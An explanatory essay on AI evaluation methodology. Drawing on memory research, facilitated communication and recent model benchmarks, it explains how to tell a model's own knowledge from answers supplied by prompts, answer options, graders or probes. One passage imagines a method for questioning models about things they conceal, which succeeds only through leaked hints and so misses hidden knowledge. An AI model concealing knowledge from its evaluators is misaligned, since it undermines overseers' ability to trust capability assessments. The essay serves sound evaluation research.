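# Separating what a model knows from what the elicitation procedure supplied

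## Two places an answer can come from

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make an AI model show what it knows or can do. An evaluator might get an answer by asking the model a question, training it a little further, or reading some of the numbers inside it. A correct answer may come from what the model knows, or the evaluator's procedure may have supplied the answer or most of what was needed to reach it. Psychologists ran into this problem with people long before anyone tested a language model. Two lines of their work, one on word lists and one on disabled people at keyboards, are still about the clearest illustrations of the two possibilities.

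### What evaluators test, and why

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its developers train it on a large body of writing. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and after each prediction the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers to make a better prediction more likely next time. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or French grammar is spread across those numbers. Nobody can look it up as they would in an encyclopedia, so evaluators need another way to get it out.

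Evaluators usually elicit what a model knows with a prompt, which is the text the model receives, such as a question, perhaps with instructions or examples. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples or rewards. A third method is to record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and try to work out what information they carry. In each case, the model under test is called the target model.

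Developers base large decisions on the results. At OpenAI, for instance, one way for a model to reach the Critical risk level for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws, and build working attacks on them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model that found the flaws only because of a tester's hints has not met this definition, however good the finished attack, because the hints are human intervention.

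Other decisions depend on a model being unable or unlikely to do something. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development is very low (METR, 2026). Anyone making such an argument has to address the possibility that the tests missed something.

### Words that pupils had learned but could not produce

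In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) tested 929 high-school pupils in the Toronto area. Each pupil heard one tape-recorded list of words, once. The words were grouped by category, and each group came after its category name. For example, pupils heard "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". They knew they had to remember only the words, not the category names. There were nine kinds of list, combining lengths of 12, 24 or 48 words with one, two or four words per category.

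Then half the pupils in each class opened a booklet of blank numbered lines and wrote down whatever they could. This is free recall, which means answering an open question with no options or hints. The other half opened a booklet that listed the category names, with blank lines after each. Until then, everyone had heard the same tape under the same instructions, and nobody knew which kind of test was coming. So a difference in scores had to come from the booklets rather than from what the pupils had stored.

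The pupils with category names recalled more words on all nine lists, though the difference on one short list was not statistically significant. The gain was largest on the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where recall rose by 19.8 words (126%), from about 16 to about 35.

Guessing could explain some of this. A pupil who reads "four-footed animals" may write "cow" without remembering anything. Tulving and Pearlstone had partly guarded against this by usually leaving the most common example in a category off the lists. They then estimated how much guessing could still contribute, using earlier records of the words people think of when they hear a category name. On average, such a word had a .065 chance of being on the list.

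They did this calculation for the list with the smallest significant gain, which had 24 words in six categories. Pupils given the category names wrote 17.7 words on average, of which 15.1 were correct. Pupils without them wrote 14.6, of which 13.4 were correct. The names therefore added 3.1 words, and at this list's hit rate of .052, luck would account for .16 correct words. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words, more than ten times as many.

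On the list with the largest gain, suppose every pupil given category names had guessed on all of the 32 or so lines that would otherwise have stayed blank. By the same arithmetic, at .078, the highest average hit rate for any of the nine lists, those guesses would have added two or three correct words, whereas the pupils gained nearly twenty.

On the lists with two or four words per category, the category names helped pupils recall words from more categories, but did not increase the number of words they recalled from each category they remembered. Pupils who recalled anything from a category recalled 2.32 words from it on average, with or without the names.

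Memory research still uses Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between information that is *available*, meaning it is in memory at all, and information that is *accessible*, meaning the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. The extra words were available to both groups but accessible mainly to the group given the category names. In Koriat's (2000) everyday example, a person cannot recall an acquaintance's name but remembers it later or picks it out of a list. A failure to recall is therefore poor evidence that the memory is gone. Tulving and Pearlstone also showed this by giving the category names to the blank-line pupils afterwards. On every list but one, these pupils then recalled significantly more words than they had without the names.

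The researchers chose category names because a category name narrows the search but still leaves the pupil to produce the word. Showing pupils the words themselves and asking which ones had been on the tape would have supplied the words being tested.

### Whose words were on the keyboard

Facilitated communication also began with the idea that people know more than they can express. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of a person who cannot speak, often because of autism or cerebral palsy, while the person points at letters or types. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* traces it to Rosemary Crossley's work with teenagers in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow recall in *Clever Hands* (2003) that people who had never spoken seemed to type meaningful sentences and even long reports. Based on what she had typed,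 a court allowed one girl with a severe intellectual disability to leave her institution and go to school. In several American cases, the typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

If the proponents were right, the supporting hand worked like a category name, giving access to language the person being helped already had. The alternative was that the helper was writing the messages. Observers could not tell which was true by watching the typing, because under both accounts the messages would be correct and fluent whenever the helper knew what they should say.

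Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, used pictures of familiar objects to separate the two accounts. They tested the 12 most competent typists in an institutional autism programme, along with nine helpers. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a site run by opponents of the method, the helpers firmly believed in it and told their clients that the purpose was to show others that it was real. In the decisive condition, the client and the helper each looked at a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes not. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the picture the helper had seen. If the client saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the typed answer might be "cup" but was never "key".

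Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995), in *An Experimental Analysis of Facilitated Communication*, varied the helper's knowledge more finely, with five helpers and seven clients in familiar pairs and surroundings. The helper had the same information as the client, no information, or false information. The typing was correct only when the helper had the same information.

Giving the helper false information can rule out explanations that withholding information cannot. Defenders of facilitated communication have argued that tests make clients anxious, or that autistic people have trouble finding words under pressure. Either might explain a blank or a jumble of letters when the helper knows nothing, but neither explains a correctly spelled name for an object that only the helper was shown. This kind of test, called a false-target control, runs the same procedure aimed at a wrong answer to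 see whether it produces that answer too, and it works just as well on machines.

Later studies had similar results. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tested 11 pairs on tasks much like their ordinary sessions. When the helper did not know the answer or could not see the keyboard, the pairs gave only three correct or partly correct answers in total. The paper also notes that every uncontrolled study had supported the method. Those designs could not have produced any other result, so counting studies would have made the method look well supported when it was not. Mostert (2001), in *Facilitated Communication Since 1995*, reviewed the newer research and reached the same conclusion as earlier reviews. A few writers still defend the method, as in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, but the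 blind tests are strong evidence against it.

The helpers were not cheating. They did not know that the answers were their own, which may be the most useful part of the story for anyone who tests models. Wegner and colleagues reproduced the effect with 19 students. Each student rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", while a partner's fingers lay on top. The experimenter told the student not to answer the questions but to sense, from tiny muscle movements, how the partner wanted to answer. The partner was working for the experimenters and heard only the question numbers, not the questions. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, where chance would give 50%. Every student credited the partner with some influence on the answers, 36% on average, although the partner had none.

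How much credit students gave the partner had no detectable relation to how many answers were right, but it did depend on their beliefs. In a follow-up, students who had first watched a film praising facilitated communication gave the partner 41% of the credit, and even those who had watched a film debunking it still gave 24%. The two groups' accuracy did not differ. So an operator's sincere impression that the answer came from the other side is evidence of what the operator believes.

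### The counterfactual test

Pupils given category names and clients given a supporting hand both produced right answers with help. A *cue* is anything in a procedure that helps the model or person reach an answer, whether or not it contains the answer. The category names revealed what the pupils knew by making available knowledge accessible, whereas the helper's hand supplied the clients' answers. A *supplied answer* is a correct answer that the same procedure would also have produced from a model lacking the knowledge.

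That definition doubles as a test. Would this procedure have got the same answer from a model that does not know it?

For the word lists, the stand-in for such a model is someone who never heard the tape. If that person saw the category names, each guess would have roughly a .065 chance of matching a word on the list. Pupils who had heard the 48-category list and then saw the names got 74% of the words. The gap between those figures is the evidence that the pupils knew the words. For facilitated communication, the gap disappears. The third experiment by Wegner and colleagues came close to testing the counterfactual directly. It used a partner who could not have known the answers, and 87% of the easy questions were still answered correctly.

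The amount of help is a bad guide to the result of this test. Printing 48 category names on a sheet is a lot of help but supplied very little, while hand pressure so slight that the person applying it may not notice supplied everything. The polish of the output is no better a guide. In one of the controlled studies, by Vazquez (1995), a client saw a banana, but the typing described a "little green garbage truck" in perfectly good English.

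It is easy to find a person who has not heard a list, but testing a model requires a control model that lacks the knowledge and is otherwise as similar to the target as possible. Plain questioning does not show in advance whether a model has the knowledge or lacks it. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model holds but does not show when asked, the machine counterpart of available but inaccessible memories. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical in a comparison of behavior alone, since both score zero and further training may improve both.

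Some answers come partly from the model and partly from the elicitation procedure. Suppose an evaluator asks a model what year Samuel Johnson's *Dictionary* was first published, and the model gets it wrong. The evaluator adds the hint that it was the year of the Lisbon earthquake, and the model correctly answers 1755. The hint contains no date, so it is useless to a model with no information about the earthquake. But a model that has the date of the earthquake and no information about Johnson will also answer 1755.

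The test seems to give two results here because "lacks the knowledge" doesn't specify which knowledge. If the claim is that the model knows when the *Dictionary* appeared, the answer is supplied, because the procedure would still produce 1755 from a model that lacked that fact but could date the earthquake. If the claim is that the model can date the earthquake, the answer is good evidence, because the procedure fails without that knowledge. The evaluator therefore has to name the piece of knowledge before applying the test. The evaluator also has to consider a third model, which knew the date of the *Dictionary* all along but needed a hint to produce it, and whose answer looks exactly like the others.

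Training can create the same mixture. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how a single training example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about which rule governs a set of data. A model might already be able to apply any of a hundred rules but have no information about which one the evaluator wants. Training on one example identifies the rule, and the model then does the whole task. The same example would do little for a model that could apply none of the rules. The evaluator seems to have supplied the choice of rule and the model the ability to follow it, and a report that mentions only one of these will mislead some readers.

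### Two errors

An evaluator can credit the model with what the procedure supplied. This error did serious harm in facilitated communication. Calculator and Hatch (1995) examined a case in which typed allegations had kept a father out of his home for six months. In their tests, whether the son's typing was correct depended on what the helper knew.

For a safety decision, the danger is trusting a method that has only worked when the questioner already knew the answer. Suppose a team wants to question models about things they conceal. It tests its questions on a model whose secret it already knows, and the questions unintentionally hint at that secret. The model produces it, so the method looks excellent. The team then uses the method on a new model whose secrets nobody knows, finds nothing, and approves the release.

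The opposite error is to miss what the model does know. A developer tests a model with plain questions, sees it fail at something dangerous, and releases it without the safeguards that a capable model would need. Donoway and colleagues warn that if the capability was latent all along, drawing it out may take so little data and computing power that people with limited resources could do it. Teaching the model a capability it lacks is harder for them.

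Trying to avoid one error tends to lead to the other. An evaluator who removes every hint, so as to supply nothing, is again giving a test with only blank lines. On that test, the pupils who heard the 48-category list would have been scored as knowing about 16 words, when they had learned more than 30.

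## Answer options: recognising instead of recalling

Tulving and Pearlstone were careful not to show their pupils the words they were testing, but many tests of language models show the correct answer. A multiple-choice question lists it among wrong ones, so it tests only recognition, which means picking or confirming an answer that the question displays. Test designers like this format because a computer can grade a letter instantly, whereas a free answer may be right in many wordings.

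### Five ways to the right letter

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One of its questions is which bassist formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr.

A model might recall Paterson's name without the options. It might be unable to produce the name but recognise it on sight. It might have no information about Paterson but know that Grant was a guitarist and Kerr a drummer, and eliminate them, which leaves a 50% chance. It might exploit a pattern in the wrong options, such as a name that looks out of place. Or it might guess and be right a quarter of the time.

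The grader receives the same letter in every case. Recognition is evidence of knowledge by the counterfactual test, because a model that had never encountered Paterson's name in this connection could not have recognised it. This holds even though recognition may look like the most suspicious of these routes, since the question printed the name the model gave. A guess is not evidence of knowledge, and neither is an answer reached from a pattern in the options. Elimination shows knowledge of Grant and Kerr but not of who played bass.

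Options also help by exposing mistakes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that models typically begin by working on a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their answer is not on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. An open question gives no such sign that the first answer was wrong.

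### Subtracting the guesses

Examiners have a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a test-taker knows a share K of the answers, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest with success rate g. The score p is then

p = K + (1 − K)g,

which rearranges to

K = (p − g) / (1 − g).

If a model scores 70% on a four-option test and g is 25%, K is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. But 25% is the success rate of random guessing, and a model that lacks the knowledge may do better. If the model scores 40% when shown only the options, using 40% for g lowers K to 0.30/0.60, or 50%, although the model's answers to the full test are the same.

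A figure of 40% is realistic. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The table gives its scores on five widely used tests. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images, the model saw neither the image nor the question.

| Test | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
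| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Adding wrong options does not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, using a language model to write the new ones, and the options-only score rose slightly even though random guessing became much less successful. Removing bad questions did not work either. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of an older test, HellaSwag, created partly because models could answer so many of the original items without the question. After training on the options, Qwen3-4B scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

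It is less clear which of these figures belongs in the formula. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. For a model that scores 70% on the full test, K is 67% if g is 10%, 61% if g is 23%, and 49% if g is 41%. The 41% figure reflects training to answer from the options alone, and a model without that training may not use the same patterns when it also has the question. A model can also sometimes infer the question from the options and then answer it from knowledge, so subtracting an options-only score would remove some real knowledge along with the guesses. Evaluators can also replace g with the score of a control model.

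### Knowledge in degrees

The correction assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or does not. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then has to guess, scores 50%. With g at 25%, the formula gives a K of one third, but the model has partial knowledge about every question rather than knowing the answers to a third of them.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias. In a simple true-or-false test, each statement produces evidence of some strength, and the test-taker says yes when that strength passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how well the evidence separates true statements from false ones. It is usually measured by d′, the distance between the average strengths for true and false statements, divided by their common standard deviation. *Response bias* is where the threshold lies. Two test-takers with the same sensitivity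 can give very different answers because one needs stronger evidence before saying yes.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case of response bias in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They gave it 1,200 sets of premises, each with a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions did, and each of the others contained one edit that made it wrong. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time, and the correction for guessing would give an estimate of zero for its knowledge.

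A model assigns a score to every word it might write next. The researchers subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES. This margin was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of all pairings of a valid conclusion with an invalid one. But even the invalid conclusions had margins above zero, so the model answered YES to them too. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

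Villuri and colleagues then moved the threshold. They chose its new position using 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The margins had a d′ of 1.72, so the best possible threshold should give 80.5% if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The new threshold is the same for every conclusion, so it cannot have supplied the answers. If the model's margins had nothing to do with validity, moving the threshold would have left accuracy at 50%.

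The conclusions alone might still have indicated which were valid, since a negated sentence can look implausible whatever the premises. The researchers tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict validity from the model's activations. It ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time with the premises and 82% without them. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusions alone.

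They prevented this in another task, where an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the right and wrong positions were the same set of coordinates. A probe given only the positions scored exactly at chance. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on this task with its own threshold and 70.9% after the correction. Using right answers to other questions as the wrong options seems an easy precaution, at least when all the answers are of the same kind.

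Response bias also explains why the order of the options can matter. A model that favours option A does well on a test where A is often correct. To control for this, Calderon and colleagues ask each four-option question eight times, shuffling the options so that the right answer is in each position twice. They count a model as right only if it answers correctly more than half the time, so a model that always picked A would not count as right, because it would be correct only two times in eight.

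Shuffling does not remove every problem with labels. In one version of their logic task, Villuri and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the model's scores favoured the valid conclusion in only 3% of pairings. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was separating valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attaching the wrong letters. Adjusting the threshold did not correct this.

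Adding "none of the above" makes it harder to succeed by choosing the least bad option, because the model has to decide whether any option is good enough. Chandak and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which the model saw each option separately and got credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. On hard mathematics questions, this put a model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% it got by writing free answers, but it often got different questions right in the two formats. Agreement with the true grades of the free answers was 0.43 for the separate judgements and 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Response bias is one likely reason for the mismatch, since a model that accepts options too readily can rate the right one highest and still lose the point by also accepting a wrong one.

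### Words that people recall but fail to recognise

People do not recognise everything they can recall, so recognition is more than recall with extra help. Tulving and Thomson demonstrated this experimentally in 1973, according to the CogMemo thesaurus's entry *recognition failure*. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words such as "glue" and "chair". Later they see "chair" and fail to identify it as a word they studied, but when they then see "glue", they write "chair".

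The usual explanation is that a cue works only to the extent that it matches what the person stored, which *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* calls encoding specificity. The correct answer is also a cue, and sometimes it matches poorly. For example, someone who studied "chair" next to "glue" may have stored something about broken furniture, and the word "chair" alone may not bring that back.

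How often people fail to recognise words they can recall varies a good deal between experiments. In an experiment reported in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, people learned 48 word pairs until they could recall the second word of every pair, and then failed to recognise 4.6 of those words on average.

People also fail to recognise things they can recall when the material is general knowledge, which is closer to what evaluators test in language models. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people which surnames on a list were famous, and then gave them cues to recall the same names. For example, someone might not recognise "Cooper" as famous but then produce it as the author of *The Last of the Mohicans*. People had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they went on to recall. The comparison somewhat favours recall, because "Cooper"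 alone is a weaker cue than the title of a novel. Cues can differ in the same way between test formats, so a model that fails a multiple-choice question may still be able to answer an open one.

Language models give different answers on the two kinds of task. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, took 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each. They compared the answer a model was most likely to write with the answer it was most confident in when asked whether each candidate was correct. The two matched on only 592 questions.

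Interviewers of child witnesses have a practical reason to prefer recall. Almeida, Lamb and Weisblatt (2018), in *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval*, questioned 59 children about a session of games and tasks they had taken part in. Recall prompts such as "tell me everything that happened" drew more detailed and more accurate answers than questions that offered options. But the 27 autistic children, though as accurate as the others, gave fewer correct details in response to recall prompts, so an interviewer who judged their memory by the length of their accounts would have underestimated it.

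### Free answers and lenient graders

Leaving out the answer options is the obvious way to stop them from helping. Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*, in which the target model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then compares this with a reference answer.

The second model's job is easier because it does not have to know whether the answer is true. On the mathematics questions, where a program can check the answers exactly, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97 with the true grades. DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times as large, reached only 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference, and 0.98 when it had one.

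For questions with answers in words, the researchers graded 800 model responses by hand on each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. However, the researchers had to remove questions that depended on the options, such as "Which of the following is true?", which has no unique answer without them. This cut the tests by more than half.

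On the questions that remained from GPQA-Diamond, models scored over 20% lower without options, and the best model in this 2025 comparison got 60%. Some of the drop comes from lucky guesses and patterns, and some from knowledge that the model could use to recognise an answer but not to produce one. An evaluator cannot tell how much each contributes from the two scores alone, and so needs the options-only score as well.

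With free answers, the grader can also supply the answer. Someone who has just read the reference may see it in a vague reply, much as helpers in facilitated communication mistook their own typing for their clients' words. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether their matching models accept vague replies or replies that list several answers. Their human graders also had the reference, so the humans and models could agree closely even if both were too lenient.

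*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this. One of its questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses". Gemma 2 9B never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but it did write "Volvo", which the grading counted as correct. Because "Volvo" is in the question, a model with no information about the vehicle could easily have given the same answer. The researchers also checked their grading model by hand. About 9% of the answers it accepted on questions about manufacturers were wrong, while none were wrong on questions about record labels.

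Calderon and colleagues reduce the problem by giving their graders a separate label for answers that are right but too general or too specific, and leaving those answers out of the score. Evaluators can also run a false-target control, in which they swap in a plausible wrong reference and count how many replies the grader still accepts. The grader will then reject precise replies that named the right answer but still accept replies vague enough to match anything.

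### Facts that models hold but do not state

Open questions also miss some of what a model knows, and some researchers think they miss a great deal. Gekhman and colleagues collect right and wrong answers to each question, score them by some method, and define knowledge as the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if scores computed from its activations rank the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

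Researchers tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The candidates for each question were the answers a model gave in 1,000 attempts, plus the reference answer if it was missing. A probe on the activations ranked the answers 40% better on average than the models' output probabilities did. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

All 1,000 attempts were wrong on 56% of the questions. The researchers added the right answer to these questions by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe then ranked the added answer above every wrong one, so the model seemed to know an answer it never gave in 1,000 attempts.

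This is a recognition test, so it needs the same checks as any other, including a check for luck. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the probe's results also improved on questions about spouses when the researchers added the right answers, and the published counts give those questions an average of more than 200 wrong answers each. Luck could still explain some successes on questions with few candidates. Nine per cent of all questions is about one in six of those where every attempt failed, and a random ranking would do as well if each question had five wrong candidates, one more than the Volvo question had.

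The probe may instead have been responding to where the answers came from. The model generated all the wrong answers, while the added answer came from a database. If the two sources differed in style, the probe could use that difference to pick out the added answer without drawing on the model's knowledge. This is less likely because the probe was trained on right and wrong answers that the model had generated. A false-target control would be a more convincing test. It would add a wrong answer from the same database, also one the model never gave, and measure how often that answer ranks first.

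Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that models tend to become more confident in a claim simply because it is shown to them, especially on subjects they know little about, so high confidence in a displayed answer may mean very little. Ranking does cancel out much of this effect, because the rival answers are displayed in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how hidden the knowledge is. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, also found that activations can indicate the right option when the model picks another. In the logic task, however, Villuri and colleagues found most of the signal in the model's ordinary output scores. Reading the activations raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by 7.6 percentage points in the smallest model and by 0.8 in an 8-billion-parameter one. According to *Masked by Consensus* (2026), a different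 model's activations can predict whether a model will answer correctly about as well as its own do, which makes it doubtful that such signals always reflect private knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues use neither probes nor answer options. They ask whether a model's failures are "empty shelves", facts it never stored, or "lost keys", facts it stored but cannot reach. To test whether a fact is stored, they give the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and have it continue the text or answer a question about it. They count the fact as stored if the model gives the right answer more than half the time on either task. They count the model as knowing the fact only if it also answers four open questions about it without the passage, two in each direction.

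The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed on 11–12% when they reasoned.

The passage might have supplied these answers, even though no answer options could have. The passage about Love and Money names the guitarist, the drummer and the keyboard player before it breaks off at the bassist, which narrows the possible answers. The researchers tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the text. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they tested, got the same passages and had not stored 85% of the facts. It should have done much better if the passages revealed the answers. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 3 1B is also worse at drawing inferences from a text, but its result makes it hard to believe that context alone explains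 a figure above 95%.

Calderon and colleagues' evidence about reversed questions is weaker, because it does depend on answer options. Models often do worse on questions that run in the opposite direction from the text they learned from. GPT-5, for instance, could answer 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored but 74% of reversed ones. With multiple choice this disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

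Answer options give a model another way to answer a reversed question. For example, "Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?" has the options Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question rules out Friends Again. For each remaining band, the model can check who the bassist was, which is the direct question it can already answer. A correct choice is still good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but not that it can recall the band when given Paterson's name.

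## Questions that suggest their own answer

A question can supply an answer even when it lists no options. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The students' estimates averaged 34 miles per hour when the question used the verb "hit" and just over 40 when it used "smashed."

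The verb seems to have affected more than the estimate. In the first experiment, a student torn between 30 and 40 could have taken "smashed" as a tip from someone who knew the answer. But a second experiment, which Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) describe in *The history of an idea*, found an effect a week later, when everyone was asked whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but about one in three of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with about one in seven of the "hit" group.

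In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Loftus asked some students how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although there was no barn. A week later, 17% of them said they had seen one, compared with 3% of students whose earlier question had not mentioned it. Answering the question as asked requires accepting that the barn existed, and someone concentrating on the car's speed has little reason to object.

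### Losing a memory or taking a suggestion

People tend to report a false detail that someone suggested to them after an event, which psychologists call the *misinformation effect*. Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989), in *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, used what was by then the standard experiment. Students watched slides of a repairman stealing a calculator from an office and hiding it in his toolbox, under a hammer. They then read a description of the theft, supposedly by a professor who had watched the slides carefully. Some descriptions mentioned only "a tool", while others mentioned a screwdriver. The students then chose between "hammer" and "screwdriver". Guessing would have given 50% correct answers on such questions, but the students got 68% right when the description had been neutral and 32% when it had been false.

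Loftus originally concluded that suggestions like this damage the memory of the event. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, showed that scores could fall even if the suggestion damaged no memories. Suppose 40 of 100 people remember the hammer. The other 60 guess, and half of them guess correctly, so 70 people answer correctly.

Now suppose another 100 people read about a screwdriver. Again, 40 remember the hammer. Of the other 60, 30 remember the screwdriver from the description and choose it, and 30 guess, 15 of them correctly. Only 55 people answer correctly, but the description didn't make anyone forget the hammer, because the 30 people who chose the screwdriver from the description already didn't remember the hammer.

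McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore devised a *modified test*, which drops the suggested item from the options. Misled people choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. Those who know only about the screwdriver now have to guess, and the score returns to 70.

| Of every 100 people | Remember the hammer | Remember only the screwdriver | Remember neither | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
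| Not misled, hammer or screwdriver | 40, all right | none | 60, half right | 70 |
| Misled, hammer or screwdriver | 40, all right | 30, all wrong | 30, half right | 55 |
| Misled, hammer or wrench | 40, all right | 30, half right | 30, half right | 70 |

If the suggestion had destroyed memories, misled people would also have done worse on the modified test. Across six experiments, misled people scored 37% on the original test, and the control group, given a neutral description, scored 72%. On the modified test, misled people scored 72% and the control group 75%.

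Ignorance alone does not explain the original-test scores. By the same arithmetic, a control score of 72% means that about 44% of people remembered the detail. Even if everyone else had taken the suggestion, misled people would have scored about 44%, but they scored 37%. McCloskey and Zaragoza had also allowed for the possibility that some people remember both tools and trust the description more than their own memory.

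In one of several replies, *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) pointed out that people can pass the modified test by knowing what they did not see. Someone who is unsure about a Coke can but certain that there was no Sunkist will choose Coke. Tversky and Tuchin therefore asked 72 students a separate yes-or-no question about each item. Of the students who had not been misled, 65% recognised the original item, compared with 43% of those who had. Both groups rejected a new item at the same rate, 76%.

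McCloskey and Zaragoza answered this too, arguing that a person who remembers only the 7-Up from the description, and assumes there was one can on the desk, will say no to Coke without having lost any memory of Coke. Tversky and Tuchin thought this could explain only part of their result, because the office was cluttered enough to have held two cans and 19% of the misled students said they had seen both.

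Reaction times also suggested some interference. In the study by Loftus and colleagues, misled students were as accurate as the others on the modified test but took longer to answer. On the original test, they chose the false item quickly and confidently, which people don't usually do when they are guessing.

The modified test is also rather insensitive. A person who loses the memory still has an even chance of guessing right, so ten lost memories reduce the number of correct answers by only five. In *Misinformation and Memory* (1989), Loftus and Hoffman discuss an experiment in which Robert Belli estimated how much correct answering came from real memory. His estimates were 32.6% for people who had not been misled and 26% for those who had, a relative loss of a fifth. If 6.6 people in every 100 lost a memory, scores on the modified test would fall by 3.3 points, which is close to the three-point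 gap McCloskey and Zaragoza found. *Recognition Performance Level and the Magnitude of the Misinformation Effect in Eyewitness Memory* (1994), by Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, pooled 44 experiments that used the modified test and found a small but reliable deficit among misled people.

Loftus and Hoffman conceded that accepting the suggestion explains much of the effect in typical experiments, and that damage to memory explains some of it. The balance depends on timing, because a person whose memory has already faded when the suggestion is made has less memory to damage and is more likely to accept the suggestion. It is still uncertain whether a damaged memory is gone or only harder to retrieve.

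The acceptance part matters most to an evaluator. A person who never noticed the tool would also say "screwdriver" after reading about one, so the answer is supplied under the counterfactual test. Here the supplied answer is wrong, but if the description had correctly mentioned a hammer, the same people would have said "hammer" and seemed to be good witnesses.

### How interviewers keep suggestions out

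Police officers and social workers usually do not know which details are false, so they cannot leave just those out of their questions. They try not to suggest anything. Almeida and colleagues interviewed children using a protocol developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. It relies on open invitations to recall the event. The interviewer can follow up with "Earlier you mentioned…" and ask the child to tell everything about that. This prompt is a cue, but it contains only what the child has already said. More specific questions ask who, where or when. Questions that offer options, or ask for a yes or no, introduce the interviewer's own ideas.

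Open questions should come first because a specific question can influence the answers that follow it. If an interviewer asks a child whether a man had a beard, a beard in the child's later free description is much weaker evidence of what the child remembers. The interviewer can still ask about the beard after the child has described the man freely.

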